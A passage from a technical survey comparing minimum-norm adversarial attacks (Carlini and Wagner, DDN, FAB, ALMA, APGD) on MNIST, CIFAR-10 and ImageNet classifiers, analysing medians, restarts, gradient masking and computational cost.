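With only 100 gradients, the gap between DDN and Carlini and Wagner's attack is much wider. Zhang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained by Madry's method. DDN succeeded on every image, with a mean distance of 0.87. One run of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 60% of images, so its lower mean distance of 0.77 is misleading. Within a distance of 0.7, DDN fooled the network on 42% of images and Carlini and Wagner's attack on 27%.

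### FAB's lead and where it comes from

Croce and Hein used three networks for each dataset: one regularly trained, one L2-trained and one L-infinity-trained. For the L2 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used 500 images per network and measured robust accuracy at five perturbation sizes. FAB ran for 100 iterations, with 1, 10 or 100 starts. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for 40 search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each, many more than in the DDN paper.

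On CIFAR-10 the two attacks found perturbations of almost the same mean length:

| CIFAR-10 network | Carlini and Wagner, mean | FAB, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly trained | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| L-infinity-trained | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| L2-trained | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A difference of 0.01 is about 1% on the adversarially trained networks, similar to DDN's lead of 1% to 3% in the other paper. The networks and the settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack also differ between the papers, so these leads can't be used to rank DDN and FAB.

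Croce and Hein's headline figure shows a much larger gap, mostly because it includes the L-infinity-trained MNIST network, on which gradients mislead many attacks. Averaged over six networks and five perturbation sizes, robust accuracy was 45.09% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 35.57% under FAB with 100 starts, a lead of 9.5 points for FAB. Without that network, Croce and Hein report averages of 40.85% and 39.57%, a lead of 1.3 points.

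Their results at each perturbation size make it possible to see how much of those 1.3 points depends on restarts. The table averages the five sizes for each remaining network:

| Network | Carlini and Wagner | FAB, 1 start | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, regularly trained | 29.88% | 29.52% | 29.20% |
| MNIST, L2-trained | 62.32% | 62.08% | 58.84% |
| CIFAR-10, regularly trained | 39.84% | 39.32% | 38.52% |
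| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained | 36.24% | 36.24% | 35.64% |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | 35.96% | 36.16% | 35.64% |
| Average | 40.85% | 40.66% | 39.57% |

With one start, FAB leads by only 0.2 points on average, or one image out of 500. Restarts add the other 1.1 points of its final lead. More than half of that final lead comes from the L2-trained MNIST network, where 100 starts lowered FAB's average by over three points.

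Restarts helped PGD just as much on that network. Its average fell from 61.72% with one start to 58.36% with 100, slightly below FAB's. So the improvement probably comes from using many starting points rather than from anything particular to FAB. Random starts might have helped Carlini and Wagner's attack too, but Croce and Hein did not try them.

FAB's stronger advantage is speed. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Carlini and Wagner's attack took 3,691 seconds and FAB took 1,209 seconds with 10 starts, or about 121 seconds per start. A single run of FAB gave about the same robust accuracy in about one-thirtieth of the time. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack took 944 seconds and a single run of FAB took about 16. Croce and Hein used an existing library's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack and their own code for FAB, so the exact ratios depend on the software. But the difference is so large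 that the software probably doesn't explain all of it.

The version of FAB with the best results, which uses 100 starts, doesn't have this advantage. It took 12,093 seconds on CIFAR-10, more than three times as long as Carlini and Wagner's attack, to lower average robust accuracy by less than one point. Ten starts are a better compromise. They gave an average robust accuracy of 39.98% over the five networks in the table and took roughly a third of Carlini and Wagner's time on CIFAR-10.

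### FAB and PGD on larger images

Croce and Hein did not run Carlini and Wagner's attack on Restricted ImageNet because the library's version was incompatible with their networks, and they would have had to rebuild the networks to use it. They therefore compared it with FAB only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are at most 32 × 32 pixels.

They did compare FAB with PGD on Restricted ImageNet, using ten starts for each. PGD was slightly better on average, leaving 31.75% accuracy compared with 33.24% for FAB, and it gave the lowest accuracy in 14 of 15 combinations of network and perturbation size. It led by between one and two percentage points on each of the regularly trained, L2-trained and L-infinity-trained networks.

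The opposite happened on CIFAR-10. On the L2-trained network, with perturbations of length up to 1.25, PGD reduced accuracy only to 31.2% even with 100 starts, while FAB and Carlini and Wagner's attack both reduced it to 11.4%. Croce and Hein chose PGD's step size by trying six values on several networks and keeping the one that worked best on average, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation for PGD's weaker result.

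PGD did slightly better than FAB on Restricted ImageNet but took more computation. It needed 4,738 seconds to cover five perturbation sizes for 50 images, while FAB needed 2,268 seconds. Croce and Hein point out that PGD could save some of this time by skipping images it had already attacked successfully at a smaller size.

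## All four attacks tested on the same networks

When Rony, Granger and colleagues introduced ALMA, they also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, DDN and FAB on the same networks, so DDN and FAB can also be compared with each other. ALMA had the smallest median perturbation, or tied for it, on five of the six CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and FAB did slightly better on the sixth. The gaps are mostly a few per cent on CIFAR-10 but much larger on ImageNet, where Carlini and Wagner's median for one network is about twice the best one.

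### The set-up

The test covers ten networks: four for MNIST, three for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one network is trained normally, one for L-infinity robustness and one for L2 robustness. Two of the MNIST networks, TRADES and CROWN-IBP, have gradients that mislead several attacks, so their results need to be considered separately.

Rony, Granger and colleagues ran DDN, FAB and ALMA for 100 and for 1,000 iterations, and Carlini and Wagner's attack for more. For each attack, they report the success rate, the median distance and the number of forward and backward passes.

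Rony, Granger and colleagues released their scripts, the MNIST and ImageNet networks, and the 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, already cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, so anyone can test a new attack on the same images. ALMA is in *Adversarial Library*, Rony's collection of attacks, which also has versions of the other three and a function that counts an attack's passes. Cinà and colleagues found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results, so a weak result for Carlini and Wagner's attack or FAB may be partly due to the implementation.

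These are the median distances at the larger budget:

| Network | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | FAB | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, regularly trained | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, regularly trained | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, L2-trained | 1.17 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
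| ImageNet, L-infinity-trained | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

### Small gaps on CIFAR-10

On the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, ALMA's median perturbation is 3% to 4% shorter than Carlini and Wagner's, which comes second on both. FAB is last on the L2-trained network, 9% behind ALMA.

Carlini and Wagner's attack is 0.01 ahead of DDN on all three CIFAR-10 networks. In the DDN paper, DDN was 1% to 3% ahead on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. These differences are small, so the ranking probably depends on the network and the settings.

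On the regularly trained network, the medians are rounded to two decimals, which is too coarse to compare the attacks closely. A median of 0.09 can be anything from 0.085 to 0.095, and 0.10 can be 0.095 to 0.105. The gap between ALMA and Carlini and Wagner's attack could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20%, and FAB and ALMA may not be exactly tied.

DDN's 0.11 on this network could be due to rounding, if Rony, Granger and colleagues left its default 8-bit rounding on. Rounding lengthens a CIFAR-10 perturbation from 0.09 to about 0.11, according to Zhang and colleagues' formula. The formula is only approximate here, because the average change per pixel value is less than half an 8-bit level. Rounding has little effect on the adversarially trained networks, so it can't explain why DDN's medians there are 4% to 6% longer than ALMA's.

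### What the averages hide

For each dataset, the paper's main results combine the networks' medians into a geometric mean, which for three networks is the cube root of the product of the medians. This keeps the network with the longest perturbations from dominating. A 10% reduction in any one network's median lowers the geometric mean by the same percentage whether that median is 0.1 or 1.

Computed from the rounded medians above, the geometric means are:

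| Dataset | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | FAB | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.405 | 0.422 | 0.400 | 0.381 |
| ImageNet | 0.572 | 0.498 | 0.354 | 0.357 |

On both adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, FAB's median perturbation is longer than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack. FAB appears slightly stronger on average only because of the regularly trained network, where its median is 0.09 against 0.10. If the unrounded values were 0.0949 and 0.0951, the order of the averages would reverse. The average would therefore mislead someone who wants to test adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which is the more common reason to run these attacks.

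On ImageNet, the averages for FAB and ALMA differ by less than 1%. FAB is about 4% ahead on the L2-trained network, ALMA is about 2% ahead on the L-infinity-trained one, and they tie on the third.

The MNIST average is even harder to interpret because it includes the two networks with misleading gradients, where an attack's median norm can be several times too large or undefined. One such failure can affect the average more than the results on the other two networks combined.

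### Why the gaps are larger on ImageNet

The Carlini and Wagner attack's median perturbations on ImageNet are 39% to 110% larger than ALMA's. Running the attack for ten times as many iterations helped little, so more computation doesn't seem to close the gap. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that most runs come within 5% of their final result in the first 1,000 iterations.

The step size is a more likely cause. In its first iterations, Adam moves each variable by about the learning rate, and at the usual rate of 0.01 this changes a mid-grey pixel by 0.005. If all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image change by that much, the perturbation has a length of

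0.005 × √150,528 ≈ 1.9.

The best median on the regularly trained ImageNet network is 0.10, so a single step can be almost 20 times as long as the whole perturbation needs to be. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, the same step is 0.28 long. That is three times the best median on the regularly trained network, but less than half the best median on the two adversarially trained ones, where Carlini and Wagner's attack does well.

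Adam's steps shrink when successive gradients point in opposite directions, so the attack can still get much closer than one full step. But the learning rate itself stays the same however long the attack runs. Brendel and colleagues' results also suggest that the settings matter. Their tuned version of the attack reached a median of 0.14 on a regularly trained ImageNet network, compared with 0.21 here. The images differ, and the networks may too, so this isn't a clean test of tuning. Still, it seems likely that a good part of the deficit on ImageNet comes from default settings and not from the method. The settings probably don't explain all of it, since 0.14 is still larger than the 0.10 that FAB and ALMA reached.

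If rounding was on, it would have hurt DDN more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' test. DDN's median of 0.17 is reasonable for an attack with rounding on.

FAB probably improved relative to the other attacks for a different reason, which is that it searched more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Judging by the pass counts, it ran once in its standard form on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it ran in its targeted variant, with nine searches per image and the best result kept.

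The targeted variant might also have done better on CIFAR-10, but probably not by enough to match ALMA. On the L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy fell by about 21 points as the perturbation length rose from 0 to 0.5, or 42 points per unit. At that rate, the variant's largest gain on those networks, 0.95 points, corresponds to a distance of about 0.02. That would close only a quarter of FAB's 0.08 gap to ALMA on the L2-trained network.

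FAB also failed to find any adversarial example for some ImageNet images. Its medians are still valid, but its robust accuracy curve levels off above zero, and the user needs another attack to estimate the smallest adversarial perturbation for the failed images.

### How few images decide an ImageNet median

The median distance also includes images that the network misclassifies without any attack. This makes a big difference on ImageNet, because adversarially trained networks have low accuracy to begin with. Croce and Hein tested two public ImageNet networks, one L2-trained and one L-infinity-trained, and found accuracies of 55.3% and 63.4% on unmodified images.

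Rony, Granger and colleagues also used public ImageNet networks, quite possibly the same ones. If so, the L2-trained network already misclassifies about 45% of the images, and each of these has distance 0. The median is then the distance at which an attack has fooled roughly another 5% of the images. It depends on the least robust tenth of the correctly classified images and hardly at all on the rest. For the L-infinity-trained network, it depends on the least robust fifth.

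The reported distances support this reading. In Croce and Hein's test of the L2-trained network, perturbations of length 3 cut accuracy to 28.3%, about half its original value. The median over only the correctly classified images would therefore be around 3, but the medians in the table are between 0.81 and 1.17.

Large gaps between medians can then correspond to small gaps in robust accuracy. Accuracy on that network fell by 27 points over a length of 3, or 9 points per unit. If it falls at a steady rate, the gaps on the two L2-trained networks translate as follows:

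| Comparison | Gap in median | Approximate gap in images out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ALMA behind FAB | 0.03 | 3 |
| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner behind FAB | 0.36 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner behind ALMA | 0.03 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, FAB behind ALMA | 0.08 | 34 |

So FAB's seemingly modest deficit on CIFAR-10 involves about as many images as Carlini and Wagner's very large deficit on ImageNet. These figures are rough, because the real curves are not straight and the CIFAR-10 rate comes from networks that may not include this one. But a difference of about three images is far too small to conclude that FAB is stronger than ALMA on L2-trained ImageNet networks.

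Rony, Granger and colleagues give no error bars, but with 1,000 images and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error from the choice of images is 1.6 percentage points. At the rates above, that is a distance of about 0.04 on an L2-trained CIFAR-10 network and 0.18 on the ImageNet one. A different random sample could therefore move the ImageNet medians by much more than the gap between FAB and ALMA. But all the attacks ran on the same images, so most of that movement would affect them equally, and the comparison between attacks is more reliable than any single median. How much more reliable depends on how often the attacks disagree on the same image, which we can't tell from the medians alone.

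### What the iterations cost

These are the total passes per image, counting as Rony, Granger and colleagues do and scaling FAB's counts up from 100 iterations:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 100 iterations | CIFAR-10, 1,000 iterations | ImageNet, 100 iterations | ImageNet, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 200 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| ALMA | 200 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| FAB | 1,201 | about 12,000 | 2,710 | about 27,000 |

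Carlini and Wagner's attack usually runs nine search steps, which take up to 18,000 passes in total at 1,000 iterations per step and up to 180,000 at 10,000.

On ImageNet at the larger budget, FAB therefore used more than 13 times as many passes as ALMA. Their medians are nearly equal, so ALMA is much more efficient there. On CIFAR-10 the ratio depends on how the gradients for ten classes are counted: it is 6 by the count above and about 1.5 by Croce and Hein's. ALMA's medians are no larger than FAB's on any of the three CIFAR-10 networks, so ALMA is more efficient by either count.

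The fairest comparison of algorithms is between DDN and ALMA, because their budgets are identical. With 1,000 iterations, ALMA's median perturbation is smaller on all six networks. Rounding could explain the gap on the regularly trained networks, and perhaps part of it on the other two ImageNet networks. It can't explain the 0.04 gap on each adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where ALMA probably finds smaller perturbations.

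With 100 iterations, ALMA's average median perturbation on MNIST was 48% longer than with 1,000, whereas DDN's medians in Rony, Hafemann and colleagues' untargeted tests on regularly trained networks were only about 1% longer. ALMA's lead at 1,000 iterations is therefore no reason to prefer it when only 200 passes are available, particularly on images that need long perturbations.

### Defaults and authorship

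Rony is the first author of both the DDN and ALMA papers, so he has a stake in two of the four attacks, although a stake in DDN would hardly lead anyone to make ALMA look better than it. The settings are a bigger concern, because Rony and his coauthors chose ALMA's while developing it, whereas the older attacks ran with their defaults. The step-size calculation suggests that defaults can seriously handicap Carlini and Wagner's attack on large images.

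However, the paper reports results that don't favour ALMA, including FAB's lead on the L2-trained ImageNet network. Most people also run these attacks with default settings, so the test is better evidence of what a typical user would get than of how well each attack could do after tuning.

### Turning a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one

Rony, Granger and colleagues also ran targeted APGD as a minimum-norm attack, by searching for the smallest length ε at which it succeeds.

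APGD follows the gradient like PGD but sets its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted region. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 iterations, and more often after that. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check improved the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

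The targeted version pushes the image towards one wrong class at a time, usually the nine with the highest logits. It tries to lower the ratio

(logit of the true class − logit of the target) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits).

The denominator differs from the one in ALMA's DLR⁺, the largest minus the third-largest logit, because that one fails when the target class has the third-largest logit. Suppose the logits are 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the target is the class with logit 2. The DLR⁺ denominator would give (6 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1. The ratio would stay at 1 as long as the order of the logits didn't change, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. Subtracting the average of the third and fourth logits instead gives (6 − 2)/(6 − 1) = 0.8, which can fall.

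Targeting makes the attack stronger. In Croce and Hein's tests, running it against nine target classes reduced accuracy on the L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks by 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points more than running it untargeted from five starts. On the L2-trained ImageNet network, the difference was 2.6 points.

To find a minimum with such an attack, one can use binary search. Start with a range of lengths that contains the answer and run the attack at the midpoint. If it succeeds, the answer is in the lower half, and if it fails, the search continues in the upper half. On the toy problem, where the boundary is at 0.4, a search between 0 and 1 goes like this:

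| Try | ε | Success | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | no | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | no | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | yes | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.406 | yes | 0.375 to 0.406 |
| 6 | 0.391 | no | 0.391 to 0.406 |
| 7 | 0.398 | no | 0.398 to 0.406 |

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had already used binary search to draw accuracy curves for simpler fixed-budget attacks, with 20 iterations at each ε and, in most experiments, a step size of 0.15ε.

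Binary search gets more information from the same number of runs than testing at a fixed list of lengths, because it picks the lengths separately for each image. Seven runs at fixed lengths give seven points on the accuracy curve, but the seven tries above locate one image's distance to within 0.008. A batch of images can go through the search in parallel.

The search relies on the attack succeeding at every length above the minimum, but a real attack sometimes fails when an adversarial example exists. If it had failed at 0.5 on the first try, the search would have discarded everything below 0.5 and could never have returned to 0.4. The search therefore needs a strong attack. Targeted APGD is a good choice because it was always less than 12 points of accuracy behind the best attack in Croce and Hein's main tests, while targeted FAB was as much as 59 points behind. Most of those tests used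 the L-infinity norm, though.

With AutoAttack's settings, one try takes up to 100 iterations for each of nine target classes, or 900 forward and 900 backward passes. Seven tries take up to 12,600 passes in total, compared with 2,000 for the longer version of ALMA. Successful tries can stop early, which reduces the total.

In Rony, Granger and colleagues' test, the APGD search matched or slightly beat ALMA on most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using roughly five to thirteen times as many passes. Where APGD found shorter perturbations, ALMA had not reached the minimum. But the differences were small, even though APGD works quite differently and used far more computation. This is some evidence that ALMA's medians on these networks are not badly wrong. Someone with that much computation could also run ALMA, DDN and a short run of FAB on every image and keep the shortest perturbation.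 The medians can't show whether this would beat APGD.

Much of the computation in binary search comes from starting again at each new radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called APGD_min that avoids these restarts by adapting the radius within a single run, much as DDN does.

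## Networks on which gradients mislead the attacks

In Rony, Granger and colleagues' test, the four attacks' median perturbation norms at the larger budget are within about 5% of each other on the regularly trained and L2-trained MNIST networks. On the two MNIST networks built to resist L-infinity perturbations, the largest median is about 1.5 times the smallest on one and more than three times the smallest on the other. Carlini and Wagner's attack fails on 97% of images on the latter network. The attacks also rank differently on these two networks, so relying on a single attack is risky there.

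### How a gradient can mislead

A gradient measures how a score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, which may not predict its response to larger changes. The loss can saturate, so its gradient is close to zero even though the logits still respond. The logits themselves can be flat around the image, so a pixel has no effect until it has changed by some minimum amount. A gradient can also be large and accurate but lead the attack to a distant part of the boundary when another part is much closer.

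Saturation is the easiest of these problems to fix. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, note that gradients at the original image are typically too small for efficient progress, so attacks often take steps of a fixed length. Fixed-length steps don't help DDN or any other attack if the gradient has rounded to zero. With cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the true class's logit exceeds all the others by more than about 104, because e⁻¹⁰⁴ is too small to represent.

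### The scale of the logits

Large logits can saturate the loss, as they did in distilled networks. Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all logits by a positive factor doesn't change the perturbation that FAB returns.

Call the factor s. The true class's lead over each wrong class becomes s times as large, and so does the gradient of that lead. FAB's estimate of the distance to the boundary is then

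(s × lead) ÷ (s × length of the gradient) = lead ÷ length of the gradient,

so FAB picks the same wrong class as before. Its flat approximation of the boundary is the set of points z where

lead + gradient · (z − x) = 0.

Both terms now contain the factor s, so the same points satisfy the equation. The projections, the weighted average and the step back depend only on the positions of these points, and s cancels in the ratio of margins used by the final search. Each iteration therefore ends at the same point as before. Adding a constant to every logit also changes nothing, because a margin is a difference between two logits.

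ALMA has the same property, because DLR⁺ doesn't change with s and the rest of the attack depends only on distances.

In Carlini and Wagner's attack, multiplying the logits by s has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight by s, so the attack can compensate only if its search reaches the right weight. On the toy problem that weight is 0.16, and multiplying the logits by a million lowers it to 0.00000016. A nine-step search that starts at 0.01 can halve the weight eight times, to about 0.00004, which is still over 200 times too large. On a real network, the attack would probably still succeed but return a longer perturbation than necessary. Dividing the logits by a million raises the right weight to 160,000, which the search exceeds only on its ninth step.

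DDN isn't protected from changes of scale either, because it uses cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein demonstrate the problem on a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss and without adversarial training. The test limits each pixel's change to 8/255, so it is an L-infinity test:

| Attack | Step size | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, original logits | ε/10 | 90.2% |
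| PGD, original logits | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB, original logits | none | 0.3% |

Rescaling accounts for most of the difference, since a larger step had no effect until the logits were smaller. In the L-infinity norm, PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so small gradients alone wouldn't have stopped it. The gradients had probably rounded to zero. Pang and colleagues had claimed 31.4% accuracy, based on a PGD attack on their new loss, and FAB's result shows that this was far too high.

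The test doesn't include the other three attacks. By the argument above, ALMA's logit ratio should protect it from this problem, whereas DDN would probably fail on the original logits because it uses the same loss as PGD. Dividing a network's logits by a constant and running the attack again is an easy way to check whether the attack has this problem on that network.

### Why L-infinity training can hide L2 adversarial examples

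Rescaling can't help when small changes to the input leave the network's output unchanged. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) argue in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that L-infinity training on MNIST produces such networks. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a network can resist small changes to every pixel by ignoring any value below a threshold.

Madry's L-infinity-trained MNIST network learned to threshold its input. Its first layer uses only three of its 32 filters, and each of those has a single non-zero weight. The layer therefore produces three copies of the image, each with a different threshold. A pixel that stays below a filter's threshold has no effect on that copy, and its gradient through that filter is zero.

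This works well against L-infinity attacks, which can't move a black pixel far enough to matter. An L2 attack can make large changes to a few pixels. For example, raising ten black pixels to a brightness of 0.5 takes a perturbation of length 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6. But the gradient at the original image doesn't indicate that these changes would help.

A small example shows how far wrong an attack can go. Take two black pixels and suppose the margin is

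margin = 0.8 − a − 8 · max(b − 0.3, 0).

If each pixel can change by at most 0.3, the margin never falls below 0.5, so the classifier is robust to L-infinity perturbations of that size. The shortest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is about (0.05, 0.39), with length 0.397. But the gradient at the original image is (−1, 0), so if all four attacks start there, they change only the first pixel and end up near (0.8, 0), with a perturbation twice as long as necessary.

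A random restart can fix this. FAB would start its second run about 0.4 from the original, and in 23% of directions this puts the second pixel above 0.3, where its gradient is no longer zero. Restarts are less likely to work this way on a real MNIST image. A random perturbation of length 1 changes each of the 784 pixels by only about 0.04, too little to raise a black pixel above a threshold like 0.3. Restarts may still help by switching on units in later layers.

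Thresholds alone don't make a network robust. When the developers of Madry's network added its learned features to a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. Adding L2 attacks to the training doesn't necessarily remove the masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on gradient-based L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. It learned to resist L-infinity attacks but only appeared to resist the other two, and its accuracy was 52% against attacks that don't use gradients. The L2 attack used in training probably followed the same misleading gradients, so training never included the examples that would have corrected the network.

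### Madry's MNIST network

Croce and Hein attacked Madry's network with L2 perturbations on 500 images. The table also includes the Linear Region Attack, an earlier and more expensive method from the same group. The figures are the accuracy left at each perturbation length:

| Attack | Length 1 | Length 1.5 | Length 2 | Length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 94.6% | 93.0% | 91.6% | 84.6% |
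| Carlini and Wagner | 88.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 46.8% |
| PGD, 1 start | 92.2% | 86.0% | 77.8% | 59.8% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 89.8% | 77.0% | 57.8% | 13.4% |
| Linear Region Attack | 73.6% | 25.8% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| FAB, 1 start | 84.2% | 47.0% | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| FAB, 10 starts | 70.6% | 20.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| FAB, 100 starts | 65.4% | 12.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The network has almost no robustness to L2 perturbations of length 2, but someone who used only Carlini and Wagner's attack would conclude that it classifies nearly two-thirds of images correctly at that length. Its developers had tested it with PGD and reported good accuracy even at length 4.5.

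Restarts matter much more here than on the networks in the earlier comparisons, where 100 starts usually lowered accuracy under FAB by about a point. But at length 2, a single run of FAB still lowers accuracy far more than PGD with 100 starts, so restarts explain only part of FAB's lead.

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues attacked Madry's network too, apparently the same one. These are their results:

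| Attack | Success rate | Median distance | Accuracy left at length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 5.29 | 93.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 2.11 | 73.0% |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 99.6% | 1.90 | 69.9% |
| Best of the three for each image | 100% | 1.83 | 67.3% |

DDN's median is 10% shorter than Carlini and Wagner's, a clearer lead than it had on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. However, in Croce and Hein's results, the median is roughly 1.46 for one run of FAB and 1.15 for 100 runs, so DDN probably also overestimated the minimum by a wide margin. The two papers used different numbers of images, but that can't explain the large gap at length 1.5 between 69.9% for DDN and 47.0% for one run of FAB.

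The implementation or settings also seem to matter on this network. Croce and Hein gave Carlini and Wagner's attack more search steps than Rony, Hafemann and colleagues did, yet it left about 62% accuracy at length 2.11 in their test, compared with 50% in the other. Some of FAB's lead over it may therefore come from the version Croce and Hein used.

It's less clear why FAB does so well. Croce and Hein say it resists gradient masking because it depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length. This can't be the whole explanation, because FAB uses the length to estimate the distance to the boundary, and their L2 version of PGD rescales every gradient to a fixed length but still fails. FAB's independence from the logit scale isn't enough either, because DeepFool shares it and did worst. A saturated loss could explain why PGD fails, but not why Carlini and Wagner's attack does, since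 that attack uses logits.

FAB's search method is a more plausible explanation. Unlike DeepFool, FAB continues after its first success and computes new gradients near the boundary. Its step length also matches the estimated distance to the boundary, which is not true of Carlini and Wagner's attack, so a step can carry it out of a flat region. This is a conjecture, since no L2 test on this network varied these features separately.

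### TRADES and CROWN-IBP

Rony, Granger and colleagues tested all four attacks on two other MNIST networks with misleading gradients, one trained with TRADES and the other with CROWN-IBP. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unmodified images against stable predictions under attack. CROWN-IBP trains a network using computed bounds on how far its outputs can move, so that its robustness to L-infinity perturbations can be proved. Those proofs don't cover L2 perturbations that change a few pixels by more than the L-infinity limit.

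The table gives median distances for a smaller budget of 100 iterations and a larger one of 1,000. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead ran nine search steps, each with 1,000 iterations for the smaller budget and 10,000 for the larger.

| Attack | TRADES, smaller | TRADES, larger | CROWN-IBP, smaller | CROWN-IBP, larger | Success on CROWN-IBP, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 3.32 | 2.28 | undefined | undefined | 2.6% |
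| DDN | 2.17 | 1.91 | 1.46 | 0.97 | 99.3% |
| FAB | 1.77 | 1.74 | 5.19 | 3.34 | 99.98% |
| ALMA | 1.74 | 1.55 | 4.96 | 1.26 | 100% |

ALMA is best on TRADES at both budgets. With 100 iterations, its median perturbation there is much smaller than any that Carlini and Wagner's attack reaches with 90,000. On CROWN-IBP, DDN has the smallest median perturbation but fails on about 70 of the 10,000 test images, while ALMA succeeds on every image with a median 30% larger.

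FAB's result on CROWN-IBP contradicts Croce and Hein's general claim that FAB does not suffer from gradient masking. It finds an adversarial example for almost every image, but its median perturbation is more than three times as large as DDN's. One possible cause is a very small gradient, which makes the boundary look so far away that FAB's flat approximation of it contains no valid image. FAB then jumps to a corner of the pixel range, which may well be misclassified but is far from the original. Running ten times as many iterations reduced the median by about a third, which suggests that FAB was still slowly moving back towards the original.

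Carlini and Wagner's attack seems to fail differently on the two networks. On TRADES, more iterations reduced its median perturbation norm by 31%, so it was still making progress. On CROWN-IBP, they raised its success rate only from 2.61% to 2.63%, and some of those successes may be images that the network misclassifies without any attack. A penalty weight that was too small is unlikely to be the cause. If the search started at the usual 0.01 and multiplied the weight by ten after each failure, the weight would have reached a million by the ninth step. More likely, the attack was stuck where the gradient was zero or pointed in an unhelpful direction.

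DDN's success suggests that the gradients were not exactly zero at most of the original images, unless its code replaces a zero gradient with some other direction. DDN may succeed because its first steps have length 1, ten times ALMA's trial step of 0.1, so it can leave a flat region almost immediately. This explanation would also fit ALMA's poor result with 100 iterations, but Rony, Granger and colleagues did not vary the step sizes to test it.

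The search over budgets with targeted APGD, which did very well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, was also unreliable. Its medians were 3.36 on TRADES and 3.57 on CROWN-IBP, even though it used far more passes than ALMA. Misleading gradients probably made APGD fail at budgets where adversarial examples exist, and binary search can't recover from such failures.

CROWN-IBP also distorts the averages for MNIST. DDN and ALMA tie at 1.61 over all four networks at the larger budget, but without CROWN-IBP, ALMA would average 1.74 and DDN 1.91. The same network accounts for most of ALMA's weakness in short runs. Without it, ALMA's average median is about 7% larger with 100 iterations than with 1,000, instead of 48%.

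### Keeping the smallest result for each image

The safest way to deal with these reversals is to run several attacks and keep the shortest successful perturbation for each image. Each result is an upper bound on the true minimum, so adding an attack takes more time but can't make the estimate worse. Averaging the results could make it worse, because one attack that failed badly could raise the average.

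In tests by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, combining three attacks lowered the mean distance on Madry's MNIST network by 8% compared with DDN alone. On their regularly trained and DDN-trained MNIST networks, the combination improved on the best single attack by less than 2%. A large gain from combining attacks is therefore a sign that at least some of them are missing closer adversarial examples.

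However, attacks can share a weakness, so a small gain does not prove that they have found the minimum. Even the best of three left 38.6% accuracy on Madry's network at length 2, where FAB with 100 starts left 0.2%. Combining attacks that search in different ways is better than adding several similar ones. On CROWN-IBP, DDN and ALMA together would give a median of at most 0.97 and succeed on every image. With 1,000 iterations each, they would use 4,000 passes, compared with 180,000 for the version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that almost always failed. On Madry's network, FAB with ten starts would be the more important addition.

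## Later attacks tested against the four

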